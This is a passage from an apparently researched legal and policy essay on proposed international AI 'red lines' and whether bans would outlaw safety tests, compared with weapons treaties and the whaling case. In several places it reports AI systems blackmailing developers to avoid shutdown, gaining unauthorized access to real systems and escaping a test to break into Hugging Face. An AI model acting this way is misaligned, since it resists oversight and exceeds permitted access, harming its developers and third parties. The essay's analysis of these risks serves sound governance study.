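The participants disliked the exceptions they discussed. They expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, on the grounds that everyone had an interest in beating rivals such as China. They also worried that countries would add carve-outs and loopholes when writing an international agreement into their own law.

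The participants came closest to a general argument against exceptions when they discussed personal data. One proposal was to reject "intent-based justifications" for collecting and using it, because these make it too easy for companies to sideline people's rights. This is an objection to rules that make the same act lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Research exceptions normally work that way, so the argument would apply to them too, but the participants applied it only to data, not to safety tests.

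The participants reached a strong consensus that independent outsiders should have to evaluate models before release. They also recommended "uplift studies", which compare what people can do alone, what they can do with an AI system's help, and what the system can do by itself, to find out whether a system had crossed the red line on manipulation. In such a study, researchers would have to let a model try to manipulate people, or do something close to it.

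The Future Society records no proposal to exempt research, testing or fiction, and no discussion of whether the tests that the participants wanted would need an exemption. The participants most likely assumed that nobody would read a red line as forbidding the test for it. That is understandable among 76 experts, several of whom presumably ran such tests professionally, but an explicit clause in a treaty would be much more reliable.

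Several participants preferred to avoid new treaties for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and wanted courts to extend the existing weapons conventions to AI. Those conventions already allow peaceful research, so a court that applied them to AI would probably keep that permission.

#### Which explanation fits

The Athens participants considered exceptions for military and security uses and feared them. The Global Call's organisers deliberately left work on the wording in general to others. Fiction seems to have been overlooked, since it didn't come up in the organisers' explanations, the LessWrong dispute or the report on Athens. The position on testing is the hardest to classify, because the same people wanted both strict bans and compulsory tests and did not explain how the two fit together. They probably never saw a conflict, and there is hardly any sign that anyone wanted to ban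 authorised testing.

### What governments said in 2026

The organisers may have left exceptions to negotiators, but most of the international texts of 2026 call for testing and reporting rather than prohibitions, so governments had little reason to discuss exceptions for testers.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, came closest to the language of the red-line statements. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that on 7 September Türk asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on what AI should never be permitted to do. He said AI was "too powerful" if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed its developers to avoid being switched off.

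Both of Türk's examples are things that testers discover. Stanciuc notes that several laboratories have found blackmail of this kind in their own published evaluations. If Türk's standard became law, the evaluation would be the main evidence of a breach, so a laboratory that looked hard for such behaviour would be more likely to find that its model was illegal than one that did not look. Türk offered no protection for laboratories that look, though he was speaking to the Human Rights Council, not drafting a law.

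Two weeks later 22 political leaders signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders want companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They complain that AI systems have recently gained "unauthorized access" to real systems, so permission matters to them, but they list no prohibitions and set no rule about authorisation.

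The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, that it specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years, and that the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks. He does not mention that this approach has an advantage for Case C, since hacking laws usually forbid access without permission and so already treat a hired tester differently from a criminal.

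According to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, Guterres told the General Assembly on 22 September that machines must never make life-and-death decisions and that killer robots "must have no place in our future". He gave no exceptions to either statement, and did not say whether a weapon that a person supervises counts as a killer robot.

The next day, Clément Delangue gave the Security Council what amounted to a practical argument for exceptions. He is a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had broken into after escaping a test. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that, by his account, the company relied on a Chinese model for its defence because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Those restrictions were set by the companies rather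 than a treaty, but a flat international ban on hacking abilities would apply to the Chinese model too, leaving a defender in the same position with no alternative.

On 24 September the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two of the Global Call's organisers, issued a new statement with AI Safety Connect, a group that arranges meetings alongside UN events. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges countries to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. A limit is milder than a prohibition because it still permits some of the activity, and governments would have to decide what to permit.

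Speakers at an AI Safety Connect conference the following day explained their worries about the process. In El Cronista's *UN*, a news agency report, the former OpenAI researcher Katarina Slama warns that it becomes very hard to give a system the right objective once people are out of the loop. That is an argument for a built-in condition on human involvement, like the one in the Beijing statement, but not against all AI work on AI. Such a condition would leave Case D lawful if the staff's reviews were genuine.

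#### Paris and Bridgetown

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the commitments cover evaluation, incident reporting and responsibility for harm. Developers promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations should focus especially on loss of control and on malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

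The signatories also agreed to publish evaluation results in a public repository, but only the "non-sensitive" ones. This is an exception to a duty of openness rather than to a prohibition. It protects testers who have found, for instance, that a model gives usable instructions for a weapon. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

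Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked states for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* lists the framework's elements as common safety measures, coordinated testing, standards, transparency and independent oversight. He did not propose a list of banned systems, though he repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he did not assume a single model for every country. Countries with different national rules could easily have different exceptions, which is close to what the Athens participants had feared.

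Military AI stayed off the summit's agenda, according to an advance report cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. For military uses, the omission works like a written national-security exemption.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country, and that her government should be able to cut off a system it had bought. The bank example resembles the point in Case C where an agent moves from the client's network into a supplier's. The client's permission would not help the laboratory there, because the supplier never gave any.

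### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines organisers wanted an agreement by the end of 2026 and had planned steps towards it. States could endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February, and the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva could produce a clear list in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome the red lines in a resolution and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. In their account of their progress, the organisers mention a workshop in Delhi during the February summit, but no endorsement by governments.

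As of late November 2026, states had not reached the agreement and were very unlikely to do so in time. The leaders' call of September resembles the joint statement the organisers had in mind, since a group of willing governments signed it. But it contains no red lines, and the signatories did not launch negotiations. A General Assembly resolution could still pass in December, but states have not agreed on a list for it to welcome.

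Guterres's timetable runs past the deadline. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states to develop the framework "within the next year", which means by November 2027. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he asked them only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue the effort.

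The United States is the largest obstacle. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States hosts the year's last major summit, the G20 meeting in mid-December. Britain has said it will put AI at the forefront when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

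In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, dpa-AFX reports. The Beijing scientists had asked for something similar in 2024, but wanted to tie market access to red lines. Shortly before the summit, governments extended their Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where campaigners want a much narrower ban. Berliner Zeitung reports that these talks will now run until 2028.

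## How the rules of treaty interpretation handle silence

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, covers written agreements between states, so its rules of interpretation don't apply to the red-line statements, which scientists and campaigners wrote. The rules would matter if diplomats copied the wording into a treaty without adding exceptions, and a government then complained about a test like Case B, in which a government institute tells a model to copy itself to a second machine on an isolated network.

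The diplomats would have to change at least the grammar, because the Beijing signatories wrote about what AI systems should not be able to do, whereas a treaty sets out what states must do. The replication clause might become "Each party shall ensure that no AI system is able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance." Under that wording, any breach by the institute would be the state's own, because the institute belongs to the government.

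The United States and India never joined the *Vienna Convention* but accept parts of it as binding. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, regards the convention's articles on interpretation as customary law, which applies to states that haven't joined and to treaties older than 1969. The court said so again on 21 May 2026, in an advisory opinion on whether a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike. The labour convention doesn't mention strikes, but the judges found by ten votes to four that it protects the right. Their reasoning is the best recent guide to how a court handles a treaty's silence.

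### Articles 31 and 32, applied to a self-copying test

Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger, 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). They must also take account of what the parties later agreed or did, and of other international law that applies between them. Judges usually consider these elements in order but treat them as parts of a single operation.

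In the strike case, the question of ordinary meaning was whether a strike is one of the "activities" that the convention lets workers' organisations arrange, and in everyday language it is. In Case B, the ordinary meaning of the clause does not cover the copying, because staff approved and assisted it. The clause could still cover the model if it is "able to" copy itself without them.

The context consists of the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes, and any related documents that the parties accepted when they concluded it. Including the Beijing signatories' demand for red teaming in a treaty would help protect testing, because a court would hesitate to read one clause as forbidding what another requires. But the demand appears separately, after the list of red lines, so a treaty that copied only the list would omit it. The original statement would then not count as context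 unless the parties had formally accepted it. A sentence in the preamble about the need for testing would avoid the problem.

The judges used the labour convention's preamble to identify its object and purpose, which was to guarantee freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. They reasoned that strikes are one of the main ways workers use that freedom. A treaty based on the Beijing statement would presumably aim to prevent catastrophes, though the statement's signatories also wanted to keep AI's benefits. The institute's test helps with prevention, because a government that never tests models can't know which ones to stop. It's harder to argue that keeping a model for months after it has passed the test serves the same aim.

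If all the parties later declared that tests on isolated networks were acceptable, interpreters would have to take this into account, and it would be nearly as good as a written exception. Later practice can have the same effect if it shows that the parties agree, but such agreement is hard to establish. In its 2026 opinion, the court held that objections from a number of states ruled out an agreement that the labour convention protected strikes, even though a significant majority accepted that it did. Likewise, if China protested against American self-copying tests, or the United States against Chinese ones, the other governments' acceptance of such tests could not establish an agreement.

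The majority's view still counted in the strike case, but only as supplementary evidence.

Other international law was more useful to the court. It relied on two human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. All but eight parties to the labour convention had joined one covenant, and all but seven had joined the other. The judges treated this overlap as a sign of a common understanding. Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach's *(Un)Common Understandings* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes this as a middle course between counting only rules that bind every party and counting some that don't bind the state in question. Judge Tomka, one of the four dissenters, wanted to count only rules that bind every party.

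No widely accepted treaty deals with software that copies itself, so the institute would have to argue from a more general rule. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research and creative activity, which could help both the institute and the novelist in Case A. But the United States has never ratified the covenant, and a general freedom of research doesn't settle whether a particular dangerous experiment is allowed.

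Article 32 lets interpreters use supplementary means, such as the drafting record and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, to confirm the meaning they have found under Article 31. They may also use these means to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012) explains that supplementary means are treated with caution because lawyers generally regard drafting records as incomplete and misleading. A court would have grounds to look at the record for the replication clause, since the condition about approval can be read in two ways and a ban on the tests needed to enforce the treaty would be close to absurd.

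If the negotiators had proposed an exemption for testing and voted it down, the institute's case would be weak. If nobody had raised the subject, the drafting record would probably make no difference. The 1948 record fell between the two. A few governments had replied to a questionnaire that the right to strike didn't belong in the convention, and the drafters left it out. But the question concerned public officials, so the court called the record inconclusive on strikes in general. Judge Tomka thought it left little doubt that the drafters had never meant to protect the right to strike.

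In *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Julia Emtseva of HEC Paris warns that the majority's method could now let other courts decide what a text means first and then set aside an awkward drafting record as inconclusive. The method could help a safety institute, but it could equally help a government that wanted to read a research exemption into a treaty whose negotiators had avoided one.

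Remarks by the scientists who inspired the treaty would carry little weight. The World Economic Forum, for example, calls the prohibited conduct "unauthorized self-replication" and says the Beijing statement explored a similar concept. This suggests that some experts thought permission made copying acceptable, but those experts were not negotiating for any state. The views of a treaty's own monitoring bodies would carry more weight. In the strike case, the court gave "great weight" to the labour organisation's supervisory committees, which had endorsed the right to strike for decades. If an AI treaty had a technical body of the kind Segerie proposed, a court might give similar weight to its repeated advice that isolated tests were lawful.

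Under these rules, the institute should win Case B on the test itself. It is doubtful whether the institute may keep the model, and a court might leave that question open. In the strike case, the judges confirmed the right but expressly declined to define its scope or conditions. They could give an opinion because the UN General Assembly had authorised the labour organisation to ask for one. If an AI treaty had neither such an organisation nor a clause sending disputes to a court, each government would probably judge its own tests.

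### Arguments that pull apart

Lawyers also use several general arguments about what a treaty leaves out, and these can give opposite answers. If a park sign allows ambulances, one may infer that fire engines must stay out. This is *a contrario* reasoning, often known by a Latin maxim that Yusuf and Peat (2017) translate as "expression of the one is exclusion of the other". On the Beijing list, only the line on replication mentions human approval. A strict reader would conclude that approval makes no difference to the line on cyberattacks, so the security firm in Case C would not be exempt even though its client has asked it to break in.

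The International Court of Justice does not read a treaty's list as excluding what it omits unless the text of all the relevant provisions, their context and the treaty's object and purpose support that reading. In its opinion on the right to strike, the Court considered a labour convention that listed rights and set two express limits, one about obeying national law and the other about soldiers and police. The Court refused to infer from these lists that the convention excluded the right to strike.

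If an AI treaty's ban didn't mention testing, the omission wouldn't prove either that the ban covered tests or that it exempted them.

Under the Lotus principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Lawyers derive it from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt* had collided in 1926, and Turkey prosecuted a French citizen. The two governments asked the court whether the prosecution broke international law, and the judges ruled for Turkey.

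The principle is less useful to a laboratory than it sounds. It concerns the freedom of states, so a company would still need its own government's permission. It also applies only after interpretation is finished. If the words "able to" cover the model in Case B, there is a prohibition, so the principle does not apply.

Finally, interpreters avoid readings that would defeat the treaty's aim. Vice-President Sebutinde argued in the strike case, as Emtseva reports, that freedom of association would lose much of its practical effect without strikes. For AI, the same reasoning could support a limited exemption for testing. A ban on testing would make the red lines unenforceable, but a generous exemption could let a developer build the systems the treaty was meant to prevent.

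The table applies each argument to the four cases, using the Global Call's impersonation example for Case A and the Beijing wording for Cases B, C and D.

| Case | Naming one exception excludes others | What is not forbidden is permitted | The reading must serve the treaty's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot plays a human for a novelist | Fiction is no excuse, but disclosure that it is an AI is | Allowed, because the rule covers only deceived users | Allowed, because nobody is misled |
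| B: self-copying test | The approved copy is allowed, whatever its purpose | Allowed if "able to" leaves real doubt | Test allowed; keeping a model that succeeds is doubtful |
| C: authorised break-in | Forbidden, because only the replication line mentions approval | Allowed only if the wording leaves real doubt about the agent's abilities | Unclear: the test helps defenders, but the agent could attack others |
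| D: model helps build its successor | Forbidden unless people both approve and assist | Allowed if it is unclear how much assistance is enough | Forbidden if human review is a formality |

In Cases A and B, the arguments mostly support the same conclusion. In Case D, the Lotus principle would resolve doubt about a quick signature in favour of the laboratory's government, whereas an interpreter who considered the aim would ask whether the staff could actually have stopped the training run. The aim should prevail there because Article 31 makes it part of the interpretation, and the Lotus principle applies only afterwards.

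Case C is the hardest. The treaty's aim would probably not exempt the security firm from the literal wording. A defender could argue that a treaty against damaging cyberattacks can't have been meant to stop companies from finding their own weaknesses, but states could sensibly ban highly capable hacking agents even for defenders and rely on human testers instead. That would be costly, and possibly unwise now that attackers have such agents, but it wouldn't be absurd.

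### The research exception in *Whaling in the Antarctic*

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* case (2014) concerned a treaty that does have a research exception. Article VIII of the whaling convention lets governments issue special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used it to run a large programme, JARPA II, in the Southern Ocean despite a moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia sued, and New Zealand joined the case to support its interpretation of the convention.

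The parties disagreed about how much a government could decide for itself. Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII was wholly outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge the character of its permits, according to ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*. New Zealand called Article VIII a limited exception that did not cover JARPA II. Australia accepted that killing whales for science could sometimes be necessary and lawful.

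The International Court of Justice held that neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of Article VIII was justified. Governments have some discretion over permits, but the court can review, by an objective standard, whether a programme falls within the exception. A government's sincere belief in its own programme is therefore not enough. The judges also said it was not their task to settle questions of scientific or whaling policy.

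The judges avoided defining science by dividing the phrase in two. The programme had to involve scientific research, and the killing had to be "for purposes of" that research. The International Court of Justice explained in its press release that both elements are necessary, so a programme can include real research and still fall outside the exception. To decide whether the second element was met, the judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

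The court compared the planned sample sizes with the number of whales Japan had actually taken, and considered the programme's open-ended time frame, its scientific results so far and its cooperation with other research institutions. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* reports that the court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be described as scientific research, but found that the evidence did not show a reasonable design. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* notes that Japan had used lethal sampling on a larger scale than was reasonable. On 31 March 2014, the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits did not fall within Article VIII, and Japan had to revoke them.

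If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a laboratory could not qualify just by calling its work "research", and a government licence would not settle the question either. A court would compare the experiment with the question it was supposed to answer. The institute in Case B would have a strong claim because it makes one copy on an isolated network, records the result and deletes the copy. A company that let thousands of agents copy themselves for a year, shared no findings and couldn't explain why it needed so many would look much more like JARPA II. A laboratory in Case D that called every new commercial model an experiment would fail the same test.

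The whaling judgment would be less useful if states copied the Beijing list, because the list has no exception to which the reasonableness test could apply. The condition in the replication line depends on approval and assistance, not purpose. A laboratory that met this condition could copy a model for profit, and excellent science would not excuse a laboratory that failed to meet it. Diplomats who want the whaling test to apply would have to write an exception based on purpose into the treaty.

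### The debate over silence

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Lotus principle should still have force. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, argues that the positivist assumptions behind the 1927 judgment are no longer tenable. Positivists of that period thought that states were bound only by rules they had consented to. Vöhringer nevertheless keeps the presumption that a state's conduct is lawful unless it violates a rule. Hulsroj (2024), in *The emptiness at the heart of international law*, calls the principle empty and thinks it has led international law astray.

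Serdy (2026), a law scholar, says many critics of the 1927 judgment attack propositions that the majority never endorsed. He separates the broad principle from the judgment's narrower rule about which states have jurisdiction when ships collide. A government defending an AI test would need the broad principle, which is the part that critics attack.

*Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus* (Kolb, 2025) discusses the difference between weak permission, where no rule forbids an activity, and strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. Under a treaty with no exceptions, a safety institute whose test fell outside the ban would have only weak permission. A claim that it had broken the treaty would probably fail, but other governments would not have accepted a duty to tolerate such tests, and a later amendment or ruling could easily remove the permission.

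Pirker and Smolka (2022) describe a grey area between cases where a treaty seems to be silent and cases where there is still text to interpret. The Beijing list has no text on chatbots that play human characters, but on self-copying tests a court can interpret "able to", "approval" and "assistance". That wording is probably why Case B is easier to resolve than the lack of a testing clause would suggest.

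An unwritten exemption could exist as an implied term. In *Implied Terms In Treaties*, Miles (2025) argues that interpreters may identify implied terms in exceptional cases, but only by interpreting the express terms under Articles 31 and 32. He adds that an implied term must be necessary, must not contradict an express term, and must take account of the nature of the treaty.

An exemption for testing under the Beijing wording might meet these conditions, because the signatories relied on empirical evaluation and mathematical proof is not yet a realistic substitute. But necessity would justify only a narrow exemption, probably limited to isolated tests and to the time the examination takes. If diplomats adopted the Global Call's phrase "under any circumstances", an implied exemption would contradict an express term.

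A state's failure to protest is also a form of silence. *State Silence as Acceptance* (Azaria, 2024) argues that there is reason in international law to presume acceptance from such silence, and that this silence can affect how treaties are interpreted over time. The judges in the strike case relied partly on the fact that Saint Lucia, which had joined neither human rights covenant, had apparently never objected to the committees' view. Judge Tomka complained that they had treated inaction as consent, and Judge Nolte, who agreed with the result, doubted that silence alone was enough. Silence is the strongest evidence of acceptance when circumstances call for a response, so a government that wanted others to accept its self-copying tests would do better to announce them than to run them in secret.

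## Treaties that pair a ban with written exceptions

Diplomats can avoid most of this argument over silence by writing down what a ban does not cover. Most of the treaties that the Global Call for AI Red Lines organisers cite as precedents do this. They include the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All five allow some kind of research, training or protective work, although three of them contain almost the same absolute phrase as the campaign's definition of a red line. The 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons outright is the main weapons treaty on the list that does not allow such work.

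A treaty can ban something "under any circumstances" and still permit certain work. Drafters have done this either by putting the permission into the definition of the banned thing or by opening a later article with "notwithstanding". An AI treaty could use either method.

### Biological weapons: a purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, member states promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use those agents for hostile ends.

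The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs according to their purpose, so its exception is part of the ban itself. The ban does not cover a vaccine factory's anthrax culture unless nobody can give a peaceful reason for holding that strain, or that much of it. The treaty sets no limit in grams, so the permitted quantity is whatever the stated purpose can justify. Article X also expressly permits peaceful research on germs and toxins, as the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, point out.

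The rules for delivery devices are stricter. Enemark argues in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that a device is illegal if it was designed for hostile use, whatever its present owner intends. In Enemark's example, a rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if its owner plans to stir paint with it. On this reading, a state could not keep a biological bomb even in a museum. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that a defensive exception would have let countries build all the parts of a weapon in the name of defence.

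The word "research" does not appear in Article I. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a British draft of July 1969 would have barred states from research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left that out. An interpreter who consulted the drafting record would probably conclude that the ban covers development but not research, though governments have never agreed on where research ends and development begins.

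#### Red teaming with germs

The United States interpreted the gap broadly. A presidential memorandum of November 1969 confined the American programme to defence but still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. Officials call trying out an attacker's methods "red teaming", a term AI companies also use for attacking their own models.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret projects of this kind, and Enemark assessed each under Article I. Project Clear Vision built a copy of a Soviet bomblet and tested it with harmless substitutes for real germs. He thinks this most likely broke the convention, because the bomblet was a means of delivery and the text makes no exception for defensive work on those. Project Bacchus tested whether a would-be terrorist could secretly assemble an anthrax plant from commercial equipment. The team made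 two pounds of a harmless substitute, and Enemark calls the project's legality questionable at best. Project Jefferson aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal, in amounts of one gram or less. He considers that probably lawful, since it served to prepare a defence against a known threat. The journalists' work was apparently the only public source on all three projects, so Enemark had few facts to judge from.

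Some government lawyers had thought that testing the bomblet was acceptable as long as nobody meant to use it in war, while others in the government replied that it was still a bomb, whatever the intent. Congress had already adopted a looser rule in the American statute on biological weapons, which exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes. The convention has no such exemption. This is an early example of what Athens Roundtable participants feared for AI, that a country would widen an exception when writing a treaty into its own law.

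Outsiders could hardly tell such work from an offensive programme. In 2004 the deputy director of a new American biodefence centre described part of its task as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that a weapons maker would describe its work in the same words. In 2005 the State Department treated Chinese papers on how long bacteria survive in the air as possible signs of a weapons programme.

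*The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* describes the same circularity. Its author studied in 1970 whether anyone could distinguish offensive from defensive research, and concluded that the answer depended largely on what one already suspected about the country concerned. In 1984 the lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated the two, and a Pentagon official answered that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to develop.

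#### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

The worst abuse of the Biological Weapons Convention came from the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of a new Soviet programme to about 1972, the year the convention opened for signature. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war, and part of the work went through Biopreparat, a civilian organisation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention. After Vladimir Putin came to power, senior officials claimed that it had been purely defensive, and the documents that could settle the matter remain secret.

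The Soviet leaders knew they were cheating, so a better purpose test would not have stopped them, though inspections might have. The convention provides for no inspections, and a decade of work on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The secret projects became public only after that. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that American allies were privately angry about the projects but kept quiet out of sympathy after the attacks of 11 September.

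A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* recounts how Russia did this in 2022, asking the council to set up an investigation into American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it. The accusation looks baseless, but even if it had been true, the United States could have blocked the investigation, because it is one of the five states with a veto.

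The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective verification mechanism, according to Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). A working group set up in 2022 has put the subject back on the agenda. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on almost all of a list of topics that future talks on verification might cover, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini has warned that the process could implode without agreement.

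An AI treaty modelled on Article I would forbid self-copying models that have no peaceful justification. The government institute in Case B would easily meet this test, as would nearly any developer who could plausibly claim a defensive purpose. Article I's stricter rule for delivery devices wouldn't help much, because an AI agent is both the thing under study and the means of attack.

### Chemical weapons: purposes, quantities and declared sites

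In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states promise "never under any circumstances" to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The room for other work is in the definition of a weapon. In Article II, which the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) publishes, toxic chemicals count as weapons except where someone intends them for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only as long as the types and quantities match those purposes. The permitted purposes are:

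- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on poisoning people as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine to treat water, even though armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War. Chlorine-filled shells could not be justified the same way, because munitions specifically designed to poison people are weapons whatever purpose their owner claims.

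*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority CWC, explains that the definition puts intent first and adds the check on types and quantities to protect against abuse of the intent test. The judges in the whaling case made a similar check when they compared the number of whales Japan killed with the research it claimed to be doing. But they had to work out that comparison themselves, sixty-eight years after the whaling convention.

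#### Limits on the deadliest agents

The drafters did not trust this general test with nerve agents and other chemicals on the convention's Schedule 1. US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the extra rules. States may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Law enforcement is missing, so a police force that may lawfully use tear gas may not use sarin. No country may hold more than one tonne altogether, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within that total, production has further limits:

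| Site | Permitted purposes | Annual production | International oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | Within the national limit of 1 tonne | Declarations, inspections, monitoring instruments |
| One additional facility | Protective only | Up to 10 kg | The same |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg each | The same |
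| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No declaration or inspection |

No reaction vessel at the small-scale facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the production line may not be built to run continuously. The government must describe a new site to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins. Each year it reports what the site made and used, and forecasts the next year's production. Inspectors at the smaller declared sites check that the quantities fit the declared need and that nobody has diverted the chemical. One member may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical to another with 30 days' notice, but the recipient may not pass it on.

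Under these rules, inspectors can weigh material instead of arguing about motives. The rules also exempt the smallest laboratories from all paperwork, on the theory that a few grams in a university can't supply an army. That theory is weaker for assassination, which takes far less than 100 grams.

The schedules only determine which chemicals get inspections; they don't define the ban. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first amended the chemical list in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. The change followed the 2018 Novichok nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. Using that agent as a weapon was already illegal, because Article II covers any toxic chemical. AI drafters face the same choice between a short list that engineers can test against and a general definition that doesn't go out of date, and the chemical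 negotiators used both.

#### Where governments evaded the rules

The convention's members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the Global Call's organisers, but that figure excludes undeclared weapons. The US State Department has found that Russia keeps an undeclared chemical weapons programme and has used such weapons twice in recent years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. In February 2026, European governments reported another case. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, identifies the substance as epibatidine, a neurotoxin from poison dart frogs. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, responded by urging inspections of suspect Russian sites and the suspension of Russia's voting rights if it refused them.

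If the accusations are true, Russia bypassed the exemption for protective work instead of using a declared facility as cover, which is some evidence that declared facilities are hard to misuse. But the rules also give governments an incentive to declare nothing incriminating. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, yet none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

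The Chemical Weapons Convention's law-enforcement exemption, which has no tonnage cap, caused an open dispute. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could claim a law-enforcement purpose. In 2021 the convention's members voted, over Russian objections, that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with that purpose.

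An AI version of the chemical rules would work reasonably well for Case B. The institute would declare its isolated network in advance, say which models it meant to test, and let inspectors read the logs. Counting copies would be difficult, because anyone with access to a model's files can make another in minutes, whereas a tonne of sarin is hard to move and a chemist needs weeks to make more. A cap of three copies would therefore have little effect without control of the site.

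### Landmines kept for training

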